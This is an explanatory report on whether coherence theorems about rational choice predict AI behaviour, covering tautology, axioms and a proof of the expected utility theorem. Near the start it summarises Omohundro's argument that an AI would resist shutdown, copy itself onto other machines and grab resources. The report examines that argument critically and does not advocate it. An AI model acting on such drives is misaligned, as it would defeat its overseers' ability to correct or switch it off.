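# Coherence theorems, axioms and ideal agents: what formal proofs about rational choice can show about AI

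## The argument to be judged and the terms it uses

Decision theory is the study of how agents choose, or ought to choose, when they are unsure what their choices will lead to. An agent is anything that makes choices, such as a person or a computer program. The field's best-known result is the expected utility theorem, which the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. Roughly, if an agent's preferences meet a short list of conditions, it chooses as if it had given every possible outcome a number and always took the option with the highest probability-weighted average. Economists adopted this as their standard account of a rational agent. Since 2007, some writers on AI safety have used this and similar theorems to predict how very capable AI systems will behave.

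Their argument runs in four steps:

1. It is a theorem that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it is representable as maximising expected utility.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced AI will be representable as maximising expected utility.
4. So it will have goals, and in pursuing them it will seek resources and protect its own existence.

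A dominated strategy is a course of action that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none.

### Who advanced the argument

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) combined all four steps in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, from a San Francisco conference on the future of AI. He argued that a self-improving system, one that understands its own workings and can change them, would find and fix its own "vulnerabilities", meaning anything in it that uses up resources without producing something it values. Evolution does this badly, because natural selection removes a wasteful habit only if the habit does harm in the surroundings an animal actually meets. He recalled a bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival and attacked it for hours every day for a month. A self-improving system would anticipate situations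 it had never met and repair itself in advance. Whatever its original design, it would become a "rational economic agent", his term for a maximiser of expected utility.

Step 4 is the alarming one, and Omohundro (2008) illustrated it with a chess-playing robot. He warned that unless its builders took special precautions, the robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, explained why. Suppose the robot ranks futures by how much chess it plays in them. It plays no more chess once it is switched off, so futures in which someone switches it off rank very low, and the robot picks actions that make them less likely. It seeks resources for a similar reason, since matter, energy, space and time help with almost any goal, including playing chess. Omohundro called these tendencies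 "drives", and allowed that an explicit goal to the contrary could override them, at some disadvantage to the system.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the website LessWrong, defended the first three steps at length in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). The people who gather around that site and his writings on probability, reasoning and AI are known as rationalists, a name that here does not refer to the older philosophical doctrine that reason is the chief source of knowledge. Yudkowsky claims that a large family of theorems supports the same conclusion, that an agent that is not defeating its own purposes can be viewed as having probabilities and a utility function. Perfect consistency usually takes too much computation, so he expected an advanced machine to have these properties "at least approximately", and as judged by human observers, who would be unable to spot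 its subtler mistakes. In a footnote, he adds that his demonstrations are intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, and that no mathematician would call them proofs.

Other versions claim less. In AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), the researcher Katja Grace argued only that the prospect of needless loss gives a system with preferences some incentive to make them consistent, though perhaps one so weak that it often makes no difference. *Math for AI Safety* (2026), a survey by the mathematician Lionel Levine meant to draw mathematicians into the field, still presents von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem as one answer to why anyone should expect agents to maximise expected utility. It adds that competition "may" select for such agents over time, whereas Omohundro had said "must". An objection can refute the stronger claim without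 refuting the weaker one, so anyone judging the argument needs to know which claim is being made.

### The vocabulary of proof

A proof in the strict sense takes place inside a formal system, which consists of a precise language, a set of axioms, and rules for deriving further sentences from them. A toy system is enough to show the parts. Let its language contain three names and the phrase "is ahead of". An axiom is a sentence that a derivation starts from, and this system has three:

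- Ann is ahead of Ben.
- Ben is ahead of Cleo.
- For any x, y and z, if x is ahead of y and y is ahead of z, then x is ahead of z.

One rule lets us replace the letters with names, and another lets us write down the "then" part of a sentence once we have the "if" part. A derivation is a finite series of such steps, and a very short one ends in "Ann is ahead of Cleo". Mathematics works the same way on a larger scale. Peano arithmetic, for example, is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. As Levine explains, calling a sentence provable in Peano arithmetic means that some finite proof in the system ends with that sentence.

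A reader can check the derivation without knowing who Ann is or what "ahead of" means. The three axioms are true of three people queuing in a bakery, and also of three runners spread out along a road. Each of these is a structure, meaning a collection of objects and relations of which the axioms can be true or false. (Logicians call this a "model", but this report uses "structure" to avoid confusion with AI models.) "Ann is ahead of Cleo" is true in every structure where the three axioms are true.

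In other structures, an axiom fails. Let "Ann" stand for paper, "Ben" for rock and "Cleo" for scissors, and read "is ahead of" as "beats". Paper beats rock and rock beats scissors, but paper does not beat scissors, so the third axiom and the conclusion are both false. The derivation is still valid, but it does not apply to this game.

### The vocabulary of choice

An agent's preferences form a structure too. Its objects are the options open to the agent, and its relation, called a preference relation, is "the agent likes this at least as much as that". A diner who likes onion pizza at least as much as pineapple, but does not like pineapple at least as much as onion, strictly prefers onion. A diner who likes pineapple at least as much as mushroom, and mushroom at least as much as pineapple, is indifferent between them. In choice theory, an axiom is a condition on a preference relation. The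 axiom of transitivity, for example, places the same condition on "likes at least as much as" that the third axiom above places on "is ahead of".

Most options worth arguing about have uncertain results, and choice theorists describe them as lotteries. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* has a homely one: hand over an apple, and a coin toss decides whether you get one orange (heads) or three plums (tails). A utility is a number that stands for how much an agent wants an outcome. Suppose that an apple has utility 1, an orange 2 and a plum 0.5, and that the plums simply add up, so that three of them are worth 1.5. The expected utility of the toss is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

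0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75

Keeping the apple has a utility of 1, so an agent that maximises expected utility makes the trade. The zero and the unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, as they are with Celsius and Fahrenheit, so doubling every utility or adding a million to each would not change the agent's choices. Utility also differs from money, since five million dollars need not be worth five times as much to someone as one million.

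An agent is "representable", as steps 1 and 3 use the word, if some function reproduces its choices, whether or not anything inside the agent corresponds to that function. The function is called a representation. Yudkowsky imagines a hospital administrator, Robert, who has a fixed budget and wants only to save as many lives as he can. Robert accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and rejects every option that costs more than $600,000, and nothing on his list falls in between. An observer can describe him as pricing a life at $510,000 or, equally well, at $590,000, though Robert may find the idea of such a price repugnant and never think of one. A representation theorem is a proof that preferences satisfy certain axioms if and only if they can be described as maximising some function. The standard example is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which has four axioms.

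Step 3 is therefore a claim about how an AI system's choices will look from outside. Omohundro went further and expected self-improving systems to represent their utility functions explicitly and protect them from change.

A second case from the same essay shows how an agent might both lack a representation and follow a dominated strategy. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She finishes with 5 apples and 1 orange, but she could have kept 8 apples and 1 orange by refusing every trade. Her trades don't fit any fixed exchange rate, because she gave four apples for each orange in the first and accepted two apples for an orange in the second. Step 1 is the general claim that an agent without a representation is always open to losses like hers.

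Coherence means satisfying the axioms of a stated theory of choice or belief. Someone who gives a coin a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails is incoherent by the standard of probability theory, because the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes cannot add up to more than 100%. The axioms have to be named because preferences that satisfy one set may violate another. Here "coherent" does not carry the mild approval it has in ordinary speech. There are six ways to rank three pizza toppings without ties, and all six are coherent. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* states explicitly that the theorems do not favour pineapple over other toppings.

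### The critics' reply, and how to test the argument

Critics answer that a proof yields only what its axioms already contain, and that people chose the axioms. Some call the theorem a tautology, a word with a strict and a loose sense. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy these four axioms, then a utility function represents them. The proof doesn't show whether a particular AI system's preferences satisfy the axioms, just as the derivation about Ann and Cleo doesn't show whether a given game is like a queue. A critic can accept the mathematics and still reject one of the axioms. *On The Independence Axiom*, a post from March 2026, rejects the axiom that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, should not change the preference between them. It argues that an agent can drop this axiom without becoming irrational or open to exploitation.

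Omohundro saw part of this difficulty from the start. In a 2007 talk, he said that the original theorists began by listing what they thought a person had to accept to count as rational, and that it is hard to argue that a system which evolved in some complicated way must obey such a list. He argued instead from what an agent loses by breaking the axioms. The two sides can thus agree about what von Neumann and Morgenstern proved and still disagree about the steps from that proof to a prediction about AI.

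A reader can use the eight checks that follow to test each step of any argument that starts from a theorem about rational choice and ends in a forecast about AI. The first three require only a close reading of the mathematics, and the last requires experiments on working systems.

1. Establish what the proof shows, and in which sense, if any, it is a tautology.
2. Trace the conclusion to its axioms, and find what each one contributes.
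3. Read the other theorems that the argument cites, and compare them with what it needs.
4. Test the reasons for the axioms: what does an agent lose by violating them?
5. Check that the claim rules something out, by naming behaviour that would contradict it.
6. List what the ideal agent leaves out, such as the cost of working out an answer.
7. Find the extra premises, above all the linking premises that connect the theorem's terms to a real system.
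8. Test the axioms on actual AI systems.

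## Establishing what a proof shows: the sense in which it is a tautology

Critics who call the expected utility theorem a tautology are right in one sense of the word. Whether that harms the argument about AI depends on which of two claims they mean, so the first check is to distinguish them. One is the conclusion that a utility function represents the agent's preferences. The other is the conditional that if the agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, then a utility function represents them.

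### The strict sense and the loose sense

The strict sense goes back to Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921). It relies on a truth table, which lists every combination of true and false for the parts of a sentence and gives the truth or falsity of the whole sentence in each case. Let P be "it is raining" and Q be "the street is wet". Logicians count "if P then Q" as false only when P is true and Q is false. The table tests the longer sentence "if it is raining, and if rain means a wet street, then the street is wet".

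| P | Q | if P then Q | P, and if P then Q | if (P, and if P then Q), then Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | true |
| true | false | false | false | true |
| false | true | true | false | true |
| false | false | true | false | true |

The last column reads "true" in every row, so the sentence is a tautology, and we can tell it is true without checking the weather. Wittgenstein concluded that tautologies give no information about the world. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formalism in the Philosophy of Mathematics* explains, he classed them as sentences that lack sense, which he distinguished from nonsensical ones. *The Fourth Way*, a philosophical book hostile to this doctrine, objects that "P or not-P" does state something, namely that one of the two is a fact, however trivial and useless that may be. The two sides disagree about what counts as content,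 but both accept that the sentence is true whatever the weather.

Most theorems fail the truth-table test. In the queue example, Ann is ahead of Ben and Ben is ahead of Cleo. Let P, Q and R be the three axioms, and S the conclusion that Ann is ahead of Cleo. "If P, Q and R, then S" is false in the row where P, Q and R are true and S is false. The table includes that row because each sentence is reduced to a single letter, which leaves out the names and the relation that the sentences share. But no structure makes P, Q and R true and S false, so the conditional is a logical truth, true in every structure, without being a tautology in the strict sense.

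The loose sense covers all logical truths, and often the whole of mathematics. It comes from the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists in the 1920s and 1930s who held that all knowledge of the world rests on experience. Rudolf Carnap, a member, later recalled that Wittgenstein had not counted the theorems of arithmetic or algebra as tautologies. The Circle extended the term to mathematics because it saw no fundamental difference between elementary logic and higher mathematics. The mathematician Hans Hahn, also a member, called mathematics tautological, and A. J. Ayer brought the doctrine to English readers in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936). Hahn and Ayer both added that an all-knowing being would have no use for logic. We need proofs because we don't see at once everything our beliefs commit us to.

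Hempel (1945) argued in *Geometry and Empirical Science* that a proof establishes only that a theorem is true if its axioms are. We can therefore write any theorem as a conditional, with all the axioms in the "if" clause and the theorem as usually stated in the "then" clause. The conclusion repeats part of what the premises already contain. For example, anyone who grants that all primes other than 2 are odd, and that n is a prime other than 2, has already granted that n is odd. Hempel allowed that a theorem can be psychologically new to us, because we had not noticed that the axioms contained it, but he thought it was never new in any other way.

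### From a derivation to a logical truth

Hempel's rewriting relies on the deduction theorem. The logician Jacques Herbrand published a proof of this theorem in 1930. If we can derive a sentence T from an axiom X, the theorem guarantees that we can also derive "if X then T" using only the axioms of logic.

The proof shows how to turn the first derivation into the second. We put "if X then" in front of every line. The line that introduced X becomes "if X then X", which is a logical truth, and any line that was already a logical truth remains one. Wherever the old derivation went from U and "if U then V" to V, the new one goes from "if X then U" and "if X then (if U then V)" to "if X then V", which is also a valid step. The last line becomes "if X then T". If there are several axioms, we can join them with "and" first. This works even for a system with infinitely many axioms, such as Peano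 arithmetic, because a finite derivation uses only finitely many of them.

The rules of standard logic never lead from true sentences to a false one in any structure. So when T is proved from X, "if X then T" is true in every structure, which makes it a tautology in the loose sense, though T alone need not be true in every structure.

A small example from choice theory shows the difference. An agent has three options, A, B and C, and there are three axioms:

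- The agent prefers A to B.
- The agent prefers B to C.
- For any x, y and z, if the agent prefers x to y and y to z, then it prefers x to z (transitivity).

The theorem is that the agent prefers A to C. If an agent prefers A to B and B to C, and never prefers each of two options to the other, three structures are possible. They differ in how the agent compares A with C.

| How the agent compares A with C | Transitivity | "The agent prefers A to C" | "If all three axioms hold, the agent prefers A to C" |
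|---|---|---|---|
| prefers A | true | true | true |
| prefers C | false | false | true |
| prefers neither | false | false | true |

The agent in the middle row prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, so its preferences aren't transitive. The conclusion that it prefers A to C is also false, but the conditional is still true. A critic who found such an agent would disprove the conclusion but not the theorem. Citing the theorem also gives no reason to think that such agents don't exist.

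Yudkowsky made this point himself in an essay from 2012, five years before he published his defence of the coherence argument. Logic, he wrote, is there to preserve truth, not to create it. One of his illustrations is a well-known false proof that 2 equals 1:

1. x = y = 1
2. x² = xy
3. x² − y² = xy − y²
4. (x + y)(x − y) = y(x − y)
5. x + y = y
6. 2 = 1

Yudkowsky found the mistake by setting x and y to 1 and checking whether each line was true. The first four lines become 1 = 1, 1 = 1, 0 = 0 and 0 = 0, but the fifth becomes 2 = 1. The mistake is therefore in the step from line 4 to line 5, where cancelling (x − y) means dividing by zero. A valid step never turns a true line into a false one, so if every step in an argument is valid and the last line is false, at least one premise must be false.

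Although he is a leading advocate of the coherence argument, he also accepted the critics' point that a logical truth holds in every possible world, so we cannot learn from it which one we live in. In his view, the great virtue of a valid argument is that it exposes its premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to name a premise they disbelieve or a step that fails.

Tautologies can still help us make predictions. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, we have watched a thousand objects fall with an acceleration of 9.8 metres per second squared, and we suspect from experience that the next one will do the same. If it does, and a building is 45 metres tall, then it follows by logic and arithmetic that something dropped from the roof will land after about three seconds. If the object floated upwards instead, the calculation would still be valid, but we would have to give up our belief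 about gravity. Every science that calculates relies on conditionals of this kind. The philosopher W. V. Quine remarked in 1936 that one could construct the same sort of conditionals from postulates for sociology or Greek mythology, and that they too would all belong to logic. So being a tautology, in the loose sense, does not make the expected utility theorem any emptier than the mathematics in a physics textbook.

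### Whether the axioms are arbitrary

The critics' reply often runs three claims together:

- A proof gives no information about which world we live in.
- A theorem holds relative to its axioms.
- The choice of axioms is arbitrary.

The three-option example supports the first two claims, but not the claim that the axioms are arbitrary, which needs its own argument. The history of geometry shows that the first two can hold even when the axioms are not arbitrary.

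Euclid's parallel axiom is that, given a line and a point not on it, exactly one line through the point never meets the first. Mathematicians tried for centuries to derive this from his other axioms. In the 1820s Nikolai Lobachevsky and János Bolyai independently developed a geometry in which there are at least two such lines, and Bernhard Riemann later developed one in which there are none. Both are free of contradiction if Euclid's is. The angles of a triangle add up to exactly 180 degrees in Euclid's geometry, less in Lobachevsky's and more in Riemann's. The surface of a globe illustrates Riemann's, if we read "straight line" as a circle that divides the globe in half. A triangle with corners at the North Pole and at two points on the equator a quarter of the way round from each other has three right angles, which add up to 270 degrees.

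Hempel inferred that mathematics establishes only what each of these sets of axioms implies, not that any of them is true. In pure geometry, words like "point" and "line" have no fixed meaning, just as "is ahead of" had none in the toy system. So far, the choice of axioms looks completely free.

The choice of axioms is no longer free once their terms refer to physical things. In *Geometry and Experience*, a lecture to the Prussian Academy of Sciences, Einstein (1921) called the axioms of pure geometry "free creations of the human mind". He then added the premise that solid bodies can be arranged in the ways that Euclid's geometry allows for its figures. This premise makes geometry a natural science, which he called "practical geometry", and only experience can show whether it is true of the universe. He said he could not have formulated the theory of relativity without seeing geometry in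 this way. On a rotating platform, for example, relativity implies that measuring rods contract along the direction of motion, so they no longer fit together as Euclid's theorems require.

Hempel's example is a survey in which Carl Friedrich Gauss measured the angles of a large triangle between three mountain tops and found that they added up to 180 degrees, within the error of his instruments. Historians have since questioned whether Gauss meant this as a test of geometry. Astronomers later observed light bending near the sun, in approximate agreement with Einstein's theory, in which space is curved and Euclid's geometry is only a good approximation over small regions. Nobody could call Euclid's axioms true or false in pure mathematics, but as claims about physical space they turned out to be false on a large scale.

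The mathematician Henri Poincaré offered the best defence of the view that the choice is a convention. An experiment can test geometry only together with physics, including the assumption that light travels in straight lines. If a triangle's angles had added up to 181 degrees, a physicist could have kept Euclid's geometry and supposed that some force had bent the light. Poincaré expected physicists always to do this, because Euclid's geometry is the simplest. Hempel replied that geometry and physics should be judged for simplicity together, and that in relativity the combination is simpler without Euclid's geometry. Einstein thought Poincaré was ultimately right, because real rods and clocks are complicated objects that a finished physics would explain, but he still thought it right to treat them as basic in the physics of his day. All three thought there were reasons to prefer some axioms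 to others, even if only for simplicity.

Even Carnap, who allowed the most freedom in choosing a system, left room for such reasons. "In logic, there are no morals," he wrote, and everyone may build whatever system they like, though it may then prove useful or useless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a case where the rules of arithmetic stay the same and only their link to the world changes. If the numeral 0 applied when there was exactly one thing of some kind, and 1 when there was none, the sums on paper would still be correct, but anyone who used them to count would go badly wrong.

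The axioms of choice theory are similar. Whether a particular agent's preferences are transitive is a question of fact once we have said what counts as a preference and an option. But unlike in geometry, many people also hold that an agent's preferences *ought* to be transitive, and observing agents doesn't settle that. This claim has to be supported by reasons, which can be good or bad, and a critic who has shown only that the theorem depends on transitivity has not yet addressed those reasons.

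### Axioms that define a kind of structure

The phrase "relative to its axioms" is ambiguous, because mathematicians use the word "axiom" for two different things. Landsman and Singh (2023), in *Is mathematics a game?*, follow the logician Solomon Feferman in distinguishing "foundational" axioms from "structural" ones. Foundational axioms, usually those of Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice (ZFC), supply a framework for mathematics as a whole. Structural axioms define a kind of thing to study within that framework.

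Groups are the standard example of the structural kind. A group is a collection of objects with a way of combining any two of them that satisfies three axioms:

- It makes no difference how we bracket a combination of three objects.
- One object, the identity, leaves every object unchanged when combined with it.
- Every object has an inverse, with which it combines to give the identity.

The integers form a group under addition, with 0 as the identity. The four rotations that bring a square back onto itself also form a group. The positive integers do not form a group under addition, because they include neither 0 nor any inverses. The group axioms specify which structures group theory is about, so they are not false just because the positive integers don't satisfy them.

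A theorem of group theory states that every group has exactly one identity. If a group had two, e and f, combining them would give e, because f is an identity, and also f, because e is an identity, so e and f must be the same. The positive whole numbers are not a group, but this doesn't make the theorem false, because it is a statement about all groups. The group axioms are part of what the theorem states, because they define the word "group".

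The expected utility theorem has the same form. It is about every preference relation that satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, and as a claim about all of those relations it holds without condition. An agent with circular preferences is not an exception, because its preferences violate the axioms, just as the positive whole numbers are not an exception to the theorem about identities.

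The theorem's proof also relies on set theory, because a utility function assigns real numbers to outcomes, and mathematicians ordinarily construct the real numbers within set theory. If we apply the deduction theorem strictly, we get the logical truth that if the axioms of set theory hold, then a utility function represents any preference relation that satisfies the four axioms. A critic who says that the theorem is "only relative to its axioms" therefore has to specify which set of axioms they mean. Doubts about set theory would apply equally to almost all other modern mathematics, including the calculations of engineers. The question worth arguing about is whether a given agent satisfies the four axioms.

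### Deductivism and its difficulties

Some philosophers have gone further and read every mathematical sentence as a disguised conditional. On this view, called deductivism or sometimes "if-thenism", "2 + 2 = 4" means that this sentence follows from the axioms of arithmetic, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deductivism in the Philosophy of Mathematics*. Bertrand Russell opened *The Principles of Mathematics* (1903) by defining pure mathematics as the class of propositions of the form "p implies q". Around the same time David Hilbert, who modernized Euclid's geometry, insisted that its proofs should still work if "points, lines and planes" were replaced with "tables, chairs and beer mugs". Landsman and Singh defend a recent version, in which it is true that a theorem follows from certain axioms, but the theorem itself is not strictly true.

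Deductivism is attractive because it explains mathematical knowledge without needing a realm of numbers outside space and time. We only need to be able to follow a proof. It also seems to explain why mathematics is useful, since its theorems must apply to any physical system that satisfies the axioms. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out five difficulties with it.

One objection to deductivism is that it replaces numbers with proofs, which may be no easier to place in the physical world, since some are too long for anyone ever to write down. Another is that Babylonian mathematicians solved quadratic equations in the second millennium BC without stating any axioms. Deductivists can answer that the Babylonians' methods were good because they reliably gave the results that a proof would have given.

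Deductivism also faces a threat of regress. The sentence "'2 + 2 = 4' follows from the axioms" itself looks mathematical. If it is, a deductivist has to read it as the claim that this sentence follows from some axioms, and then has to read that claim the same way, without end. The way to avoid this is to accept from the start that facts about what follows from what are plain facts that need no such reading.

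Applications cause trouble because ordinary and scientific sentences mix numbers with things in the world. The encyclopedia's example is "My favourite things are the number 7 and this chair". The half about the chair is not a claim about what follows from axioms, and it is hard to see how to read the two halves in different ways. Decision theory is full of such sentences. For example, "This agent gives an apple a utility of 1" is about both an agent and a number.

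The last and most serious difficulty comes from Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem of 1931. It shows that any consistent formal system that contains a modest amount of arithmetic, and whose axioms a computer could list, leaves some arithmetical sentence undecidable, meaning that the system proves neither the sentence nor its negation. Most mathematicians believe that every precise statement about the whole numbers is true or false. On this view, Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, would be true or false even if no reasonable axioms settled it. For a deductivist, an undecidable sentence and its negation are both false, because neither follows from the axioms. Deductivists can reply that truth in arithmetic is always truth in some chosen system, but most of our thinking about numbers assumes otherwise. Largely for this reason, many philosophers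 moved to a related view on which mathematics is about what holds in every structure that satisfies the axioms, whether or not a proof of it exists.

None of this supports the stronger uses of the expected utility theorem. Deductivism is a claim about all of mathematics, and the hard cases for it are sentences like "2 + 2 = 4", which do not look conditional. The conditions are explicit in theorems about groups or preference relations. Even a mathematician who thinks that numbers are as real as physical objects will agree that the expected utility theorem applies only to preferences that satisfy the four axioms.

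### Objections to the word "tautology"

Other philosophers have attacked the idea that proofs are tautologies. Poincaré asked in *Science and Hypothesis* (1902) why mathematics is not one gigantic tautology if its theorems follow by logic alone. He answered that mathematicians also use induction, the principle that if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every whole number has it. He held that induction goes beyond logic and gives mathematics real novelty. Even if he was right, we can add induction to the axioms, as Peano arithmetic does, and the deduction theorem still applies.

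In the 1970s the logician Jaakko Hintikka objected that views like Hempel's make it hard to see why anyone bothers with proofs. A common way to measure the information in a sentence is by the possibilities it rules out. A logical truth rules out none, so it contains no information, and someone who has spent ten years proving a theorem has apparently learned nothing. Hintikka called this the "scandal of deduction". He proposed a second measure, surface information, which a deduction can increase when it brings new objects into the reasoning. If he is right, Hempel was too quick to call the novelty of theorems merely psychological. It may be a real discovery that four conditions on preferences, none of which mentions numbers measuring desire, are enough to produce such numbers. But we learn nothing from that discovery about which agents satisfy the conditions.

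Truth tables settle whether a sentence is a tautology in the strict sense, though each new part doubles the work, and a sentence with twenty parts needs more than a million rows. But Alonzo Church proved in 1936 that no mechanical procedure can correctly determine, for every sentence, whether it is a logical truth in general. This is part of why a tautology in the loose sense need not be obvious, and why an agent can accept some axioms without knowing all that follows from them. (Theorists who assume otherwise credit their agents with logical omniscience, an idealisation covered in the sixth check.) Church's result limits the search for proofs, but a computer can check a formal proof line by line once someone has written it down. Landsman and Singh add the small reservation that users of such software have to trust the core of the program, since checking it with another program would raise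 the same question about that program.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is that no consistent system of the kind just described can prove its own consistency. He used it against the Vienna Circle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Philosophical Argument About the Content of Mathematics*, his target was the view, which he attributed to Carnap, that there are no mathematical facts. A contradiction implies every sentence, including every sentence about the physical world. So anyone who claims that mathematics has no factual content needs to know that it is consistent, and proving that will need stronger mathematics than the mathematics in question. Defenders of Carnap answer that he drew the line between mathematics and fact only within a chosen system, so he never needed a guarantee of consistency.

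This bears on grand claims about mathematics as a whole. For a particular theorem, it is only a warning that the axioms might contradict each other, which would make the conditional true but worthless. We can rule that out for the four axioms as securely as we can for the rest of ordinary mathematics, because any agent that maximises expected utility has preferences that satisfy them.

Lewis Carroll raised a different puzzle in 1895, in a dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise. The tortoise accepts P and "if P then Q", but will not accept Q until Achilles adds a further premise, that if both of these are true then Q is true. The tortoise then asks for another premise to connect all three to Q, and so on without end. The usual moral is that an argument needs rules of inference as well as premises, and that adding premises cannot replace a rule. *The Fourth Way* accepts this but denies Wittgenstein's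 further conclusion that the laws of logic are superfluous, because we still need them to explain why the step from P to Q is a good one and the step from Q back to P is not. In a formal proof, "the theorem follows" means that it follows by stated rules. An extra axiom will not help someone who, like the tortoise, accepts the four axioms and the proof but not the conclusion.

Quine took up Carroll's puzzle in the same 1936 essay to attack the idea that logic is true by convention. There are infinitely many logical truths, so we could not adopt them one at a time. We would have to adopt a few general conventions and derive the rest from them, which already takes logic. If anything, this counts against the critic who thinks that proofs rest entirely on arbitrary choices, because some logic has to be in place before anyone can choose anything by convention.

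So none of these objections undermines the modest claim that the conditional is a logical truth if its derivation is correct. But a derivation can have a gap, and Hempel describes one that lasted for more than two thousand years. A median of a triangle is a line from a corner to the middle of the opposite side, and the usual proof that the three medians meet in a point begins by drawing two of them and marking where they cross. Any drawing shows them crossing inside the triangle, but this does not follow from Euclid's axioms. Modern geometers had to add axioms about which points lie between which others. The conditional with only Euclid's axioms on the left is therefore not a logical truth, although geometers had thought it was proved.

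### Carrying out the check

To apply the check to an argument about AI, take three steps.

1. Write the theorem as a conditional, with every axiom on the left.
2. Make sure that a proof exists and that it uses nothing beyond those axioms.
3. Find the place where the argument asserts the conclusion without the "if", and the premise that is supposed to allow this.

In the four-step argument set out earlier, step 1 is a conditional claim about agents in general, and whether anyone has proved it is a separate question. Step 3 is the unconditional claim that sufficiently advanced AI will be representable as maximising expected utility. It follows from step 1 together with step 2, the premise that such an AI will not pursue dominated strategies. Step 2 is a claim about machines, and no theorem supports it. The argument still uses its theorem correctly, because this premise is explicit and readers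 can reject it.

The same argument fails when someone shortens it to "it is a theorem that advanced AI will maximise expected utility", which drops the condition and makes a forecast look mathematically proven. Mistakes of this kind are common. Yudkowsky complained in his 2012 essay that much of the press had reported simply that the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought we live in a computer simulation. Bostrom's argument was that we must either reject one of two premises about the future of computing or accept that we almost certainly live in one.

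An argument can also fail less visibly, by using "rational" in two senses. "Rational agents maximise expected utility" follows from the theorem if "rational" means "satisfies the four axioms". In ordinary speech, a rational agent is good at working out how to get what it wants. If the word has the first meaning in the theorem and the second in the forecast, the argument needs an extra premise, which nobody has defended, that agents who are good at working out how to get what they want also satisfy the axioms.

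Critics who only call the theorem a tautology also fail the check. They describe the conditional correctly but give no reason to doubt step 2 or any of the axioms. *On The Independence Axiom* does better because it names an axiom to reject and gives reasons.

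## Tracing a conclusion to its axioms: the expected utility theorem

The second check is to find where the proof uses each axiom. A reader can do this for the expected utility theorem with finitely many possible outcomes, whose proof takes about a page. Removing an axiom then shows what kind of agent it excluded and how much of the conclusion still holds without it.

### The axioms in words and symbols

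Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, illustrates the theorem with a traveller who likes Paris best, then Rome, then a remote village. The letters p, q and r stand for lotteries over these holidays, and a guaranteed trip to Rome counts as a lottery that gives Rome with probability 1. We write p ≿ q if the agent likes p at least as much as q, p ≻ q if it strictly prefers p, and p ∼ q if it is indifferent. The mixture αp + (1 − α)r is the lottery that gives p with probability α and r otherwise.

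- Completeness: for any p and q, either p ≿ q or q ≿ p, or both. The agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if p ≿ q and q ≿ r, then p ≿ r.
- Independence: for any p, q and r, and any α strictly between 0 and 1, p ≿ q if and only if αp + (1 − α)r ≿ αq + (1 − α)r. Mixing both lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, never changes the preference.
- Continuity: if p ≻ q ≻ r, then there are numbers α and β strictly between 0 and 1 such that αp + (1 − α)r ≻ q and q ≻ βp + (1 − β)r. Paris with a small enough risk of the village still beats Rome, and the village with a small enough chance of Paris is still worse than Rome.

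The definition of a lottery also assumes that a lottery over lotteries is the same as a single lottery with the probabilities multiplied out, so a 0.5 chance of a ticket that gives a 0.7 chance of Paris counts as a 0.35 chance of Paris. An agent that enjoyed the suspense of a second draw would distinguish between the two, so the theorem does not cover it. The theorem also takes the probabilities as given, unlike the one the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954.

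### The proof

Let M(α) be the gamble that gives the best outcome with probability α and the worst outcome otherwise. We measure everything else against these gambles.

1. *Find the ends of the ruler.* Completeness lets us compare any two outcomes, and transitivity stops the comparisons from going round in a circle, so a finite set of outcomes has a best member b and a worst member w. Here b is Paris and w is the village. If the agent were indifferent between b and w, it would be indifferent between all outcomes and, by independence, between all lotteries. A utility of 0 for everything would then represent it. From here on, suppose that b ≻ w.

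2. *Show that a higher chance of b is better.* Compare M(0.7) with M(0.4). We can describe both as giving Paris with probability 0.4 and the village with probability 0.3. In the remaining 0.3, M(0.7) gives Paris and M(0.4) gives the village. The two gambles are therefore mixtures of Paris and of the village with the same third lottery, in the same proportion. Since b ≻ w, independence implies that M(0.7) ≻ M(0.4). The same reasoning works for any two chances.

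3. *Match each outcome to a gamble.* Paris matches M(1) and the village matches M(0), as does anything the agent likes equally. For Rome, which lies strictly between them, transitivity and the previous step imply that if M(α) beats Rome, so does every gamble with a higher chance of Paris. So there is a boundary c, such that every gamble above c beats Rome and no gamble below c does. Suppose that M(c) itself beat Rome. By continuity, we could mix in a little of the village and still beat Rome, which would give a winning gamble below the boundary. Suppose instead that Rome beat M(c). By continuity, we could mix in a little more of Paris and still fall short of Rome, which would give a losing gamble above the boundary. Both are impossible, and completeness leaves only Rome ∼ M(c). No other chance will do, because every other gamble is strictly better or worse than M(c).

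4. *Define utility.* The utility u(x) of an outcome x is the chance of b in the gamble that matches it. So u(b) = 1 and u(w) = 0. This step is a definition and needs no axiom.

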